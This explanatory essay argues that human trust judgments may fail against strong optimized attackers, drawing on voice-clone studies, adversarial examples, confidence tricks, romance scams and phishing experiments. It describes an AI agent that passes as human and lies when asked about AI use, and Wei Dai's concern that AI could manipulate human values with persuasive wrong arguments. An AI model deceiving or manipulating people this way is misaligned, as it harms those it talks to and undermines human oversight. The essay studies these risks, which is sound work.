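# Scams, phishing and advertising as evidence that human judgment fails under optimized pressure

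## The argument that human judgment has rarely been tested by a strong opponent

People spend much of the day deciding whom to believe and what to agree to, such as whether a caller is really from the bank, whether a used car is sound, or whether to sign a contract. They are usually right. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, relies heavily on such judgments, because developers train AI systems on human approval and count on people to notice when a system misleads them. Some writers in the field argue that the good everyday record shows little about how robust these judgments are, because few capable optimizers have tried to defeat them. An optimizer is a person, organisation or program that tries many options and keeps those that best serve its goal. These writers point to confidence tricks, phishing (deceptive messages that ask for a click,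 a password or a payment) and persuasion research as cases where someone did try.

### A familiar voice

Recognising a partner's voice on the phone is among the safest judgments of trust in ordinary life. In *Highly accurate and robust identity perception from personally familiar voices*, Kanber, Lavan and McGettigan recorded sixteen couples and tested whether each person could tell their partner's voice from two others. When the clips were filler sounds such as "um", averaging about 0.6 seconds, listeners recognised their partner 91.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They recognised a voice learned in a few minutes of training 64.4% of the time. When they heard whole sentences in their partner's natural voice, they were right 98.9% of the time.

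Software can now copy voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used AI to clone the voices of 220 speakers and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who did not know that any voice was synthetic. The median listener answered "same person" every time when both clips were real and came from one speaker, 83.3% of the time when one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, and 11.1% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

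*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a newer and larger study, collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners matched a clone to its source in 59% of answers, two real recordings of one person in 69%, and recordings of two different people in 26%. The rate for clones is therefore roughly three quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same person. The same calculation on the medians from Barrington and colleagues gives about four fifths, so the two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers.

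Most of these listeners did not know the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* includes the caution that a clone which fools strangers may not convince someone who knows the original speaker well, and none of these experiments played people a clone of their own partner. Criminals have tried something similar in "distress scams", where the caller imitates a relative in an emergency. According to PPC Land, in *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million*, the FBI recorded a little over $5 million in claimed losses from voice-cloned distress scams in 2025, a tiny part of the AI-linked total. That figure would leave out victims who never learned that the voice was synthetic, but most calls that sound like a relative really are from that relative.

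### The five steps

The general argument runs as follows.

1. People judge trust and consent by cues, meaning observable signs from which they infer something they cannot see. They take a uniform as a sign of authority, and a signature as a sign that the signer knew what the page contained.
2. Whoever controls the cues can supply them without the thing they normally accompany.
3. Deception succeeds more often as attack effort rises. Attack effort is the skill, information about the target, time and number of attempts that an attacker spends.
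4. Daily life contains few capable attackers.
5. Everyday success is therefore poor evidence of how people would judge under strong pressure.

The five steps, if correct, give a reason to stop concluding from an uneventful life that people's judgment would withstand a strong opponent. They do not prove that it would fail.

Evidence from voices supports the first two steps well. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, a 2026 study of simulated scam calls, participants tried to tell AI voices from human ones in sixteen excerpts and on average did worse than chance. They relied largely on hesitations, pauses and emotional expression, which are sensible cues but had stopped distinguishing the two because current speech software increasingly reproduces them.

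The argument depends mostly on step three, which has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, the best available attack never gets less successful as the attacker's budget grows. This is true almost by definition because, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a more powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one. When a machine learning paper reports that success fell with a larger budget, they take this as a sign of incomplete testing. The argument needs the strong reading, on which success keeps rising and rises a long way, and that doesn't follow from any definition.

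Step four has a parallel in computer security. Gilmer and colleagues describe statistical malware detectors, which make mistakes even on ordinary test files. Companies often assume that a motivated attacker could fool these detectors, and deploy them where attackers have little economic reason to try. Such a detector can have a good record and still be easy to fool. Human judgment might likewise have a good record partly because skilled swindlers have little to gain from targeting most people on most days.

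### Two error rates

The ordinary error rate is how often a judgment is wrong on the cases that everyday life happens to supply. The error rate under attack is how often it is wrong when someone who wants it to be wrong chooses the cases, within a given budget. Write $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict on case $x$, $y$ for the true answer, and $D$ for the mix of cases in daily life. The ordinary error rate is

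$$e_0=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,J(x)\neq y\,].$$

Now let $A_B$ be the set of strategies that cost an attacker at most $B$ in attack effort, and let $(x_a,y_a)$ be the case that strategy $a$ puts before the judge. The error rate under attack is

$$e(B)=\max_{a\in A_B}\Pr\,[\,J(x_a)\neq y_a\,].$$

A random sample of cases is enough to estimate $e_0$, but measuring $e(B)$ requires the best attack possible with budget $B$, and nobody knows what that is. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the same difficulty with image-recognition programs. It distinguishes the true risk under attack from the risk measured against one particular attacker, and calls the difference "obscurity", because the errors exist but this attacker fails to find them. Similarly, the success rate of an actual swindler gives a lower bound on $e(B)$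 for that swindler's budget, but no upper bound.

A toy case shows how far apart the two rates can lie. Suppose a randomly chosen deceptive message fools a certain judge 1 time in 1,000. A sender writes $N$ variants, each with the same independent chance of working. The probability that at least one of them works is

$$1-(1-0.001)^N.$$

The chance that at least one variant works rises from 9.5% for 100 variants to 63.2% for 1,000, even though the judge is just as accurate on each one. For 5,000 variants it is $1-0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%, and the sender can expect around five to work.

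The result depends heavily on the assumption that each variant succeeds or fails independently, but somebody who sees through one fake invoice will probably see through the next. If the 5,000 variants are rewordings of 50 distinct ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the probability that at least one succeeds drops to $1-0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%.

### Finding the message that works

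Even if the variants are independent, a working message is useless to a sender who cannot tell which one it is. Nobody can easily test a person thousands of times, because each failed attempt takes time and may put the target on guard. A sender who gets ten tries before the target stops reading has a 1% chance of success in the toy case. Gilmer and colleagues list, among the basic facts to settle about any attack, whether the attacker can see inside the system and, if not, how many times the attacker may query it.

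An attacker can get around this problem by spreading the attempts over many people. If 5,000 people each receive one message, and each has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of falling for it, somebody almost certainly will. But the chance for any particular recipient is still 1 in 1,000, so the success comes from the number of people targeted and isn't evidence that a determined attacker could fool a chosen person.

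Attackers can also rehearse. Those who cannot query an image-recognition program often work on a substitute until they find an input that fools it, then try that input on the real target. Uesato and colleagues warn that the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target. Con artists rehearse too, since they learn from one victim what to try on the next. How long people stay protected from such attacks depends on how good a substitute an attacker can get.

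### Where the analogy comes from

The language of attackers and budgets comes from research on image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "bird" to a photograph. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a judge, human or machine, get it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues stress that an input is adversarial because of who supplied it, and need not be special otherwise. They add that camouflage and disguises deceive human judges too. They treat the subject as an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once someone optimizes for it.

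The best-known attack turns the training method against the classifier. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, sets out the mechanism. During training, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each internal parameter would alter the classifier's error, and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker makes the same calculation for the pixels of a picture and adjusts them to increase the error. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$, no larger than some limit $r$, that solves

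$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big),$$

where $f$ is the classifier, $y$ the correct label and $L$ the size of the error. A person looking at the result sees the same bird. The classifier returns a wrong label with great confidence.

Researchers still dispute why such inputs exist. One explanation in the essay, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, is that classifiers use faint patterns that help predict the label but that people never notice. As evidence, a classifier trained only on adversarially altered images did well on ordinary ones. Another experiment in the essay is more relevant to the five steps. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors in ten million samples. But most axes of the boundary it had learned were wrong, so a search could still find points on the spheres that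 it misclassified.

The history of defences also shows that weak tests can make a defence look stronger than it is. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that other researchers had quickly shown most published defences to be incorrect. Uesato and colleagues had already measured how several defences performed against stronger attacks. Two that kept 75% accuracy against the original attacks fell to 0% and to under 10%, and a third fell from 36% to under 1%. The exception was adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers. Its accuracy stayed close to the original 47%.

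Even that method has not made classifiers label images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study from November 2026, tested 60 people on images generated to make pairs of robust classifiers give opposite labels. None of the four classifiers agreed with people more often than chance, while other people's answers predicted a person's answer about 85% of the time. Because the images were designed to produce disagreement, the result describes the hardest cases and not typical photographs.

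Classifiers, then, can be accurate in everyday use and survive weak attacks, yet fail almost completely against strong ones. Whether people are like this is a separate question. *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) reported that image attacks do carry over to human vision to some degree. But an attacker can often read a classifier's internals and query it for hours without being noticed, and nobody has that access to a person.

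### The exchange between Wei Dai and Rohin Shah

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, extended the analogy from perception to human values. Dai saw no reason to expect people's values to be free of the weakness that classifiers have. Even an AI system sincerely trying to learn what people most want might in effect be searching for adversarial examples, and find irresistible entertainments or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also thought attack was easier than defence. A manipulator can optimize for a clear measure of success, whether the target has accepted the new value, but a defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and it is unclear how to do that.

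Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. Shah expected quick, intuitive value judgments to go badly wrong in circumstances far from present ones. But people can also reason explicitly and have some grasp of what they know, which should let them notice an attack. Shah added that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one in which humans evolved, whereas classifiers fail on inputs very close to their training data.

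Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other, since people feel confused when the two disagree, and that confusion is a warning. But both can err in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or one can be so confident that it overrides the other. A persuasive wrong argument would be an adversarial example for explicit reasoning. Dai concluded that such checks may often protect people from other humans but probably would not hold against heavier optimization. Shah agreed on balance that persuasive wrong arguments of this kind are likely to exist, but found the case for them less clear than the case for adversarial images.

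Neither side had measurements. Dai offered Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults as possible cases of successful exploitation, but these examples fit poorly with step four, because if human recruiters can already do this, capable attackers are less rare than the argument supposes. Another participant asked what it could mean for values to be wrong, since they can't be checked against a correct answer the way a photograph's label can. Dai replied, admittedly informally, that people's values probably make sense only in a limited range of situations, and that their reactions outside it deserve no special authority. If so, even a corrigible AI system, one that keeps its users informed, in control and able to correct it, would depend on users whose judgment can fail.

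Scams are clearer evidence of failed judgment than anything about values, because the victim's belief can be checked against a fact, such as whether the caller is really the victim's son. They are also narrower evidence, because a person deceived about a fact may still hold all the same values.

### What vigilance would predict

Another explanation for people's good everyday record is that they are hard to fool because they are vigilant, meaning they have habits and mental checks for testing what others tell them. They compare a claim with what they already know, or ask what the speaker stands to gain. Some checks don't depend on the cue being faked. A father who hangs up and dials his son's usual number defeats a perfect voice clone as easily as a poor one. If this explanation is right, the causation in step four may also run the other way, with capable attackers scarce because vigilant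 people are unprofitable to attack.

Both explanations predict few errors at low attack effort, but their predictions diverge as the budget $B$ grows. If people are merely untested, $e(B)$ should stay low for small budgets and then keep climbing as attackers add skill and information, until most targets fail. Further attempts should keep helping the attacker, roughly as in the toy case. If people are vigilant, $e(B)$ should rise at first, because some people are careless or tired, and then level off well below 1, because every fraud must at some point ask for money or access, and that request can prompt checks however convincing the cues were. Further attempts should help the attacker less and less, and may even teach the target what to look for. Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender gains a large advantage when the attacker has to commit to a method first.

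The level at which the error rate plateaus matters, as well as whether it plateaus at all. Suppose it levels off at 5% per person, which is respectable resistance for an individual. If an organisation has 100 people who err independently, and a single mistake lets the attacker in, the chance of a breach is still 99.4%.

People cannot decide between the two explanations from everyday experience, because almost all the attempts they encounter took little effort. Stronger evidence comes from cases in which an attacker spent weeks on one person, or could try thousands of versions of a message and see which ones worked.

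## How a confidence trick wins trust

Confidence tricksters put weeks of work into misleading one person, an effort that people rarely face in everyday life. They succeed largely by exploiting habits of trust that usually serve people well.

### Believing by default

People believe what they hear by default, unless something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie. The communication researcher Timothy Levine calls this truth-default theory in *Deception and Deception Detection*. Levine argues that presuming honesty is highly adaptive because it makes communication efficient and most communication is honest. Most people lie infrequently, and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world where everyone had to assess the truth of every piece of information they received. The drawback of presuming honesty is that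 people occasionally believe a liar.

People are only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths, even when they are looking for lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to do this without special training or equipment. In a typical study, people judged statements from strangers that lasted about 52 seconds each, and usually half the statements were lies. People were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

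Because people lean towards belief, their accuracy depends on how much honesty surrounds them. Levine and Hee Sun Park put this into a formula. If $h$ is the share of statements that are honest, and $a_T$ and $a_L$ are the shares of truths and lies that people judge correctly, then

$$\text{accuracy}=h\,a_T+(1-h)\,a_L.$$

By Bond and DePaulo's figures, people tell lies from truths with 54% accuracy when half the statements are honest, about 60% when 95% are honest, and 47% when every statement is a lie. In the extreme case, someone who believed everything in a community where 95% of statements were true would be right 95% of the time but wrong about every lie.

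These experiments leave out much of what protects people in practice. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the speaker and the judge already knew each other, and only about 12% of the groups of judges had any special incentive to get the answer right. The judges also couldn't check what they were told. According to Levine, people outside the laboratory discover most lies afterwards, from a confession or from evidence that contradicts what they heard. A swindler who needs weeks of cooperation therefore has to control the evidence as well as tell a good story.

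Trying harder to seem honest doesn't reliably help a con artist. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong motive to convince others looked more deceptive, and that accuracy at detecting lies varied little from study to study. Levine's explanation is that most people lie fairly well, and that how honest someone seems has little to do with how honest they are. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), an analysis of the cues people use to judge deception, found that people strongly associate it with seeming incompetent. A polished swindler therefore gives them less reason for suspicion. Con artists gain more by putting extra effort into the victim's surroundings.

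### Cues that work until someone fakes them

In everyday life, people rely heavily on four cues to decide whom to trust: familiarity, authority, the behaviour of other people and a record of small promises kept. Each is reliable for a different reason.

Familiarity is hard to fake face to face. Stajano and Wilson (2009), in *Understanding scam victims*, note that people are good at recognising those they know, by face, voice or shared memories, but bad at working out whether a stranger really is a police officer or a bank clerk. With strangers, they rely on signs of authority, such as a uniform. These signs are usually accurate because impersonating officials is rare and heavily punished. Other people's behaviour is also informative when they decide independently, so a restaurant full of customers who each chose it separately is probably decent.

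Keeping a promise is evidence of honesty because ordinary cheats tend to break theirs. Suppose honest people repay a small loan 95% of the time and ordinary cheats 20% of the time. Each repayment multiplies the odds that a borrower is honest by $0.95/0.20=4.75$, so three repayments multiply them by about 107. Now suppose the cheat wants a much larger loan later and repays every small one to get it. Each repayment then multiplies the odds by $0.95/1$, so the same three repayments slightly lower them and give the lender no reason to trust the borrower.

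Stajano is a computer security researcher at Cambridge. Wilson recreated scams for *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series that played them on unsuspecting members of the public, filmed the results with hidden cameras and then returned the money. From several hundred such scams the two drew seven principles:

- **Distraction:** people absorbed in what they want fail to notice what else is going on.
- **Social compliance:** people have learned not to question authority.
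- **Herd:** even suspicious people relax when everyone around them seems to take the same risk.
- **Dishonesty:** a victim who has joined in something illegal will find it hard to ask for help.
- **Deception:** people take things and other people for what they appear to be.
- **Need and greed:** a swindler who knows what someone badly wants can use it to steer them.
- **Time:** people who must decide quickly reason less and rely more on impulse.

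A television series is a good source on how tricks work but not on how often they succeed, because producers can leave out the failures. When one woman flatly refused to give her personal details to a fake recruitment agency, the producer cut her from the programme despite Wilson's protests.

### The stages of the big con

The classic account of a long con is *The Big Con* (1940) by the linguist David Maurer, who learned about the elaborate swindles of early twentieth-century America from the confidence men whose slang he studied. He listed ten steps, from finding a wealthy victim to keeping the police from acting. In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), the sociologist Erving Goffman analyzed what happens to victims after they lose their money.

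The operators begin by investigating someone with money. The "roper", who has picked this victim out in advance, then meets him on a train or in a hotel. The victim sees a pleasant, prosperous stranger and assumes that they met by chance, which is reassuring because a chance acquaintance has had no time to prepare a lie. Chance meetings sometimes did lead to honest money. Luc Sante, introducing a later edition of Maurer's book, suggests that some victims may have known people who made timely investments in Oldsmobile or Goodyear in much the same way.

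The roper then introduces a second operator, the "insideman", who shows the victim how to make a large sum dishonestly, perhaps by betting on a fixed contest. The operators have an answer ready if the victim asks why anyone would share such an opportunity. In one early version, the roper posed as a rich sportsman's resentful secretary who could not bet against his own employer and needed a partner to place the bets. The victim realizes that there is a fraud but thinks somebody else is the target. Need and greed draw him in, and because he has agreed to cheat, the dishonesty principle now applies to him too.

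Next, the operators let him win. He risks a modest amount and receives real money, so he concludes that the method works and that his partners keep their word. The operators pay him so that he will hand over a larger sum, which they intend to keep.

The con men then find out how much money the victim can raise and send him home to get it. Nobody guards him on the trip, so he feels free to back out and believes the decision is his own. Secrecy and time pressure keep him from consulting a banker or a friend, the outside opinion most likely to save him. He would have to admit that he was planning a fraud, and he believes the opportunity will soon be gone. Maurer describes victims at this point selling property, borrowing from friends and embezzling from their employers.

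The victim brings the money to the "big store", a fake gambling club or broker's office where all the staff and other customers work for the operators. He sees staff at work and prosperous-looking customers placing large bets, and infers that an established business has satisfied many people before him. Forty customers look to him like forty separate judgments in favour of the place, though a single group arranged them all. The trick uses the herd and deception principles, and also distraction, because he is watching the bet.

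Then an apparent accident or mistake wipes out the victim's stake, and he infers that a sound plan failed through bad luck. In the boxing version, one fighter seemed to die in the ring, and everyone hurried out of town for fear of a manslaughter charge. If people discover most lies through later evidence, as Levine argues, this stage is very useful to the operators because it supplies an innocent explanation for the loss, and some victims never learned that they had been cheated.

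Other victims grow angry, and one operator may stay behind to calm, or "cool", them. The victim sees a sympathetic companion helping him accept what has happened, and infers that this person is on his side. Goffman argues that the lost money explains only part of the anger. By joining the scheme, the victim committed himself to the belief that he was shrewd and gave up the excuses that had protected him from failure. The operator offers him a new way to see himself that lets him take the loss and go home quietly. In one scam described by Stajano and Wilson, an accomplice claims to have lost money too and warns the victims that a gang might take revenge if they go to the police.

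Confidence men and police officials told Maurer that about 90% of victims never complained to the police. If that is even roughly right, people seem better at judging whom to trust than they are, because many of their worst mistakes go unreported.

### Did more effort bring more success?

Maurer's history offers some evidence that results keep improving as attackers put in more work. Street card games brought in bets of five or ten dollars. Between 1880 and 1900, operators with simple premises were content to take $25 to $200 from a victim. Operators then began staging boxing matches and foot races. They at first regarded $5,000 as an exceptional haul, but one such store later took $50,000. In 1940, Maurer gave $75,000 as an example of a big store's take.

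The takings rose several hundredfold over a few decades as the staging became more elaborate, though some of that increase probably came from choosing richer victims. More importantly, the figures cover only how much each victim lost and leave out everyone who became suspicious and walked away. They support the view that greater effort let swindlers take more from the people they fooled, but they don't show whether it let them fool a larger share of people. Maurer's informants were proud of their craft and had little reason to dwell on failures.

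Maurer also wrote that a confidence man prospers only because his victim is dishonest, and he endorsed the old saying that you can't cheat an honest man. That fits the games he studied but not fraud in general. Stajano and Wilson first called one of their principles "greed", then added "need" because many victims want nothing shameful. Someone who urgently needs money for an operation, for example, finds it very hard to question an offer of help. Other victims are trying to be careful. The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), describes costly scams that begin with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, and persuade people to move their savings to protect them.

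Suspicion does not always stop an attacker who can respond to it. Wilson once posed as a parking attendant in Las Vegas, and one driver refused to hand over his car because a fake attendant had robbed him before. Wilson let him park it himself, in full view of the entrance, and then asked for the keys. The driver handed them over, which left the car as easy to steal as if Wilson had parked it.

As with cloned voices, a better defence is to call back on a number the swindler did not supply. Early episodes of *The Real Hustle* advised people to ring the number on a police officer's badge. Stajano and Wilson point out that a swindler can print an accomplice's number there, and recommend finding the police station's number independently.

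### The con as an industry

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. Much of it comes from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where criminal organisations force trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. The insiders were 115 low-level workers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders and money launderers.

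The fraud has three stages, which the researchers call Hook, Line and Sinker. Workers first contact many people to find promising targets. They then spend weeks or months becoming part of a target's daily life through frequent, personal messages, and gradually bring up their own supposed success as investors. Finally, senior staff take over and persuade the victim to put money into a fraudulent trading platform.

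Most of this matches the confidence games Maurer described. The early worker acts as the roper and the senior specialist as the insideman. The platform replaces the big store, and it often pays out real money at first, just as the old operators let their victims win. But the victim no longer needs to be dishonest, because the investment looks legal. The staging is also much cheaper. The big store needed a room full of actors, whereas insiders described the fake websites as inexpensive and easy to obtain.

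In one scam division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on contacting victims and building trust, through conversations that would look friendly to anyone who read them. The other 13% took the victims' money or worked in management, money laundering and technology. Insiders elsewhere also described low-level workers handling contact and trust-building while senior staff took the money.

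Such an organisation is an optimizer in a fuller sense than a lone swindler. Workers follow detailed playbooks with strict quotas, and managers revise the scripts. A lesson from one victim can therefore improve the approach to thousands of others, and new recruits don't need a con artist's talent. Workers also screen people early for wealth and for signs of susceptibility such as loneliness. To save labour for likelier victims, they drop people who reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. Because this screening removes the doubters, success among the remaining targets is weak evidence about people in general.

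These groups have begun to use large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish messages and draft replies. None described a fully automated operation. Insiders said that trafficked labour still cost less than the models and managers kept the final stage for their most skilled people.

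### A week-long test of trust

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an LLM could build trust itself. They told each participant to expect a week of text chats with two people, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was an LLM agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The researchers instructed it to pass as human and used software to delay its replies and add small typing errors. The other was a university recruit with six hours of training. Both followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

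Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished. Of those, 46% complied with the LLM's request and 18% with the human's. Participants also gave the LLM higher overall trust scores, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two partners were equally trusted ($p=0.007$). The gap was clearest on emotional trust and felt connection. It was smaller on reliability, where it could more easily have arisen by chance ($p=0.076$).

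The compliance result is less secure than the trust result. With 22 participants, the percentages mean that about ten people complied with the LLM and four with the human. The 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 27% to 65% for the LLM and from 7% to 39% for the human. Since every participant had both partners, the natural test looks only at those who complied with just one. It gives a $p$-value between 0.03 and 0.18, depending on how many people complied with both. The LLM also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some people may have found one more useful.

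The request was harmless, too. Installing a free app because a friendly acquaintance suggests it may be good judgment, and many people who would do so would refuse to send the same acquaintance their savings. The experiment therefore does not estimate how many people an LLM could defraud, or show that the LLM would outperform professional scammers, who have far more practice than the recruits and often work under threat of violence. Requiring daily chats also removed the stage at which many real targets stop replying.

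The study is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that an LLM now well behind the best models could keep up a week of personal conversation with educated adults and gain the trust of most of them. Some participants became suspicious. One asked whether the partner was using AI, was told he was typing between work projects, and came away more convinced by him than before. Levine describes a similar pattern in experiments on lying, where merely questioning someone makes others more likely to believe that person but no better at judging whether they are lying. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an LLM, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. The clues had been available earlier, but participants noticed or understood them only once they had a reason to look.

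In a separate test on artificial dialogues, Gressel and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a safety filter from Meta, flagged 97.6% of tax scams but only 2% of romance-baiting conversations, and those few flags were all responses to innocent remarks. Tax scams contain threats and urgent demands, but the trust-building stage of romance-baiting consists almost entirely of kind messages, so a filter that examines one message at a time has little to detect. The researchers propose checking the whole conversation for patterns such as quickly growing intimacy followed by talk of money.

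### Reported losses in 2025

People reported $20.877 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). That total includes crimes other than scams, such as data breaches. Fraud made up $17.7 billion of it. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports about 453,000 fraud complaints, which puts the average loss at about $39,000 per complaint. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion to investment fraud and $929 million to confidence and romance fraud. Romance-baiting belongs to both types, so neither figure measures losses from it alone.

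The FTC, which collects its own reports, counted about $16 billion in fraud losses for the same year, an increase of about 25%. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because victims can report the same fraud to both agencies.

Both totals also miss victims who never report. People reported $12 billion in losses to the FTC for 2024, but an FTC official told Congress that the true cost may have been as high as $195.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. For older adults alone, the FTC (2025) estimated that year's losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method. Even a perfect total would not give a success rate, because no agency counts the people who ignored a scam attempt.

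## What makes people click on phishing messages

Maurer's informants kept no count of the people who walked away from a con, but phishing researchers can count the people who don't fall for a message because they know who received it. Many organisations test their staff with imitation phishing emails, often sending the same one to thousands of people. These tests give the best available measurements of how an attacker's success grows with effort.

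### What a click measures

A simulated phishing campaign starts with a lure, a story that gives the recipient a reason to act, such as an unpaid fine or a shared document. The organisation puts a different link in each email to record who clicks, and the click rate is the share of recipients who do. People who click usually see an explanation of the test and some advice. Organisations normally set their spam filters to let these messages through, so the tests measure people's judgment without the software that usually helps them.

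Many people who click on a phishing message do not go on to enter their password. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 17 phishing campaigns that a large research university ran on 19,341 employees between 2016 and 2020. About 12.5% of the emails led to a click, but in the campaigns that tracked passwords, only 3.0% led to a submitted password. The gap was narrower in a small company exercise from *A Study of Different Awareness Campaigns in a Company* (2023), where 26% of participants clicked and 17% entered their data. Some people who click are still making up their minds, and a request for a password gives them another chance to notice that something is wrong. Even a stolen password may cause no loss if the account also requires a second proof of identity. In other attacks, the click alone can do damage because the page it opens tries to install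 malicious software.

Not clicking is also ambiguous. In the university campaigns that tracked opening, people opened only about 35% of the emails, and someone who never reads a message hasn't recognized it as phishing. A low click rate can therefore overstate how well people judged the emails, even though click rates can also overstate the harm an attack would do.

### Ten lures, from 2% to 31%

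Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight monthly campaigns in 2023. The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training after a click, and the remaining group saw only an error page. Employees also received the lures in different orders, which let the researchers separate the effect of training from the effect of the lure. The campaigns used ten lures in all:

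| Subject of the lure | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.8% |
| Stolen password | 1.9% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 7.6% |
| Shared document | 9.0% |
| Shared medical document | 9.2% |
| Document to sign | 9.6% |
| Building evacuation plan | 10.3% |
| Speeding fine | 18.6% |
| New dress code | 27.7% |
| New vacation and sick-leave policy | 30.8% |

The most effective lure worked about 17 times as often as the least effective, though it took no more effort to write. All ten lures came from one training company's template library, and none required research on the recipient. Two appeared to be human resources emails about staff benefits, yet one got four times as many clicks as the other. Employees may have learned to distrust password warnings, but they would want to know about a change to their holidays and could reasonably expect to hear about it by email. In *Pwning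 Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, a conference talk by two of the study's researchers, Dameff and Mirian (2025) said that whoever controls the lures controls the failure rate.

This makes trial and error useful to an attacker. Picking one of these lures at random would get clicks from about 13% of recipients on average. An attacker who tried all ten and kept the best would get 31%, or 2.4 times as many, without writing any better. Trying more lures cannot keep multiplying clicks at that rate, because another gain of the same proportion would need a lure that worked on 75% of recipients.

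### How much training helps

Training had a much smaller effect than the choice of lure. Across the campaigns, trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those who saw only an error page. On the vacation lure, 31.0% of untrained employees clicked, and the rates in the four trained groups ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%. The medical centre also requires a yearly security course, but employees who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier.

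More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who didn't finish theirs. But they chose to finish it, so they may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, because people who finished a static page of advice showed no such improvement.

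An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), studied 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. It found that employees who saw a voluntary training page after failing a test became more likely to fall for later ones. The researchers suggest that the pages may have made people wrongly believe the company's IT department was protecting them.

In these experiments, even explicit teaching straight after a mistake barely changed what people did next. This gives little sign that repeated attempts put people on their guard, as the vigilance explanation suggested they might. People may, however, learn less from a harmless test than from a real loss.

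### Eight chances to click

After the first month, 9.7% of employees at UC San Diego Health had clicked on a link, and after the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. The median click rate for a campaign was about 10%. If every employee had an independent 10% chance of clicking each month, the share who clicked at least once in eight months would be

$$1-(1-0.10)^8\approx 57\%.$$

The match is partly luck, because two errors in the calculation roughly cancel out. The lures differed widely, and the median hides the few that worked very well. If $p_i$ is the click rate for lure $i$, independent clicks would give

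$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{8}(1-p_i),$$

which comes to about 66% for the eight lures that reached the most employees. The true figure was ten points lower mainly because the same people tended to click again. With independent clicks, about 5.5% of employees would have clicked three times or more, but 9.8% did. Staff turnover probably lowered the total a little further, since some employees received fewer than eight messages.

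Hydari and colleagues found the same pattern at their university. Employees who had clicked on one test clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. By their more conservative estimate, 85% to 90% of this apparent persistence comes from lasting differences between people rather than from the experience of having clicked. The same people also tended to click on similar messages, so variants of a message are not independent attempts. The estimated effect of an earlier click rose from 4 percentage points when the next message used none of the same persuasive tactics to 11 points when it used all of them.

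Lasting differences between employees matter more as attempts accumulate. Suppose half of a workforce clicks on 18% of messages and the other half on 2%, for an average of 10%. After 30 messages, about 73% of employees would have clicked at least once, compared with 96% if everyone had the same 10% chance. The share who have clicked keeps rising, but more slowly, because the people who have not yet clicked are mostly the careful ones.

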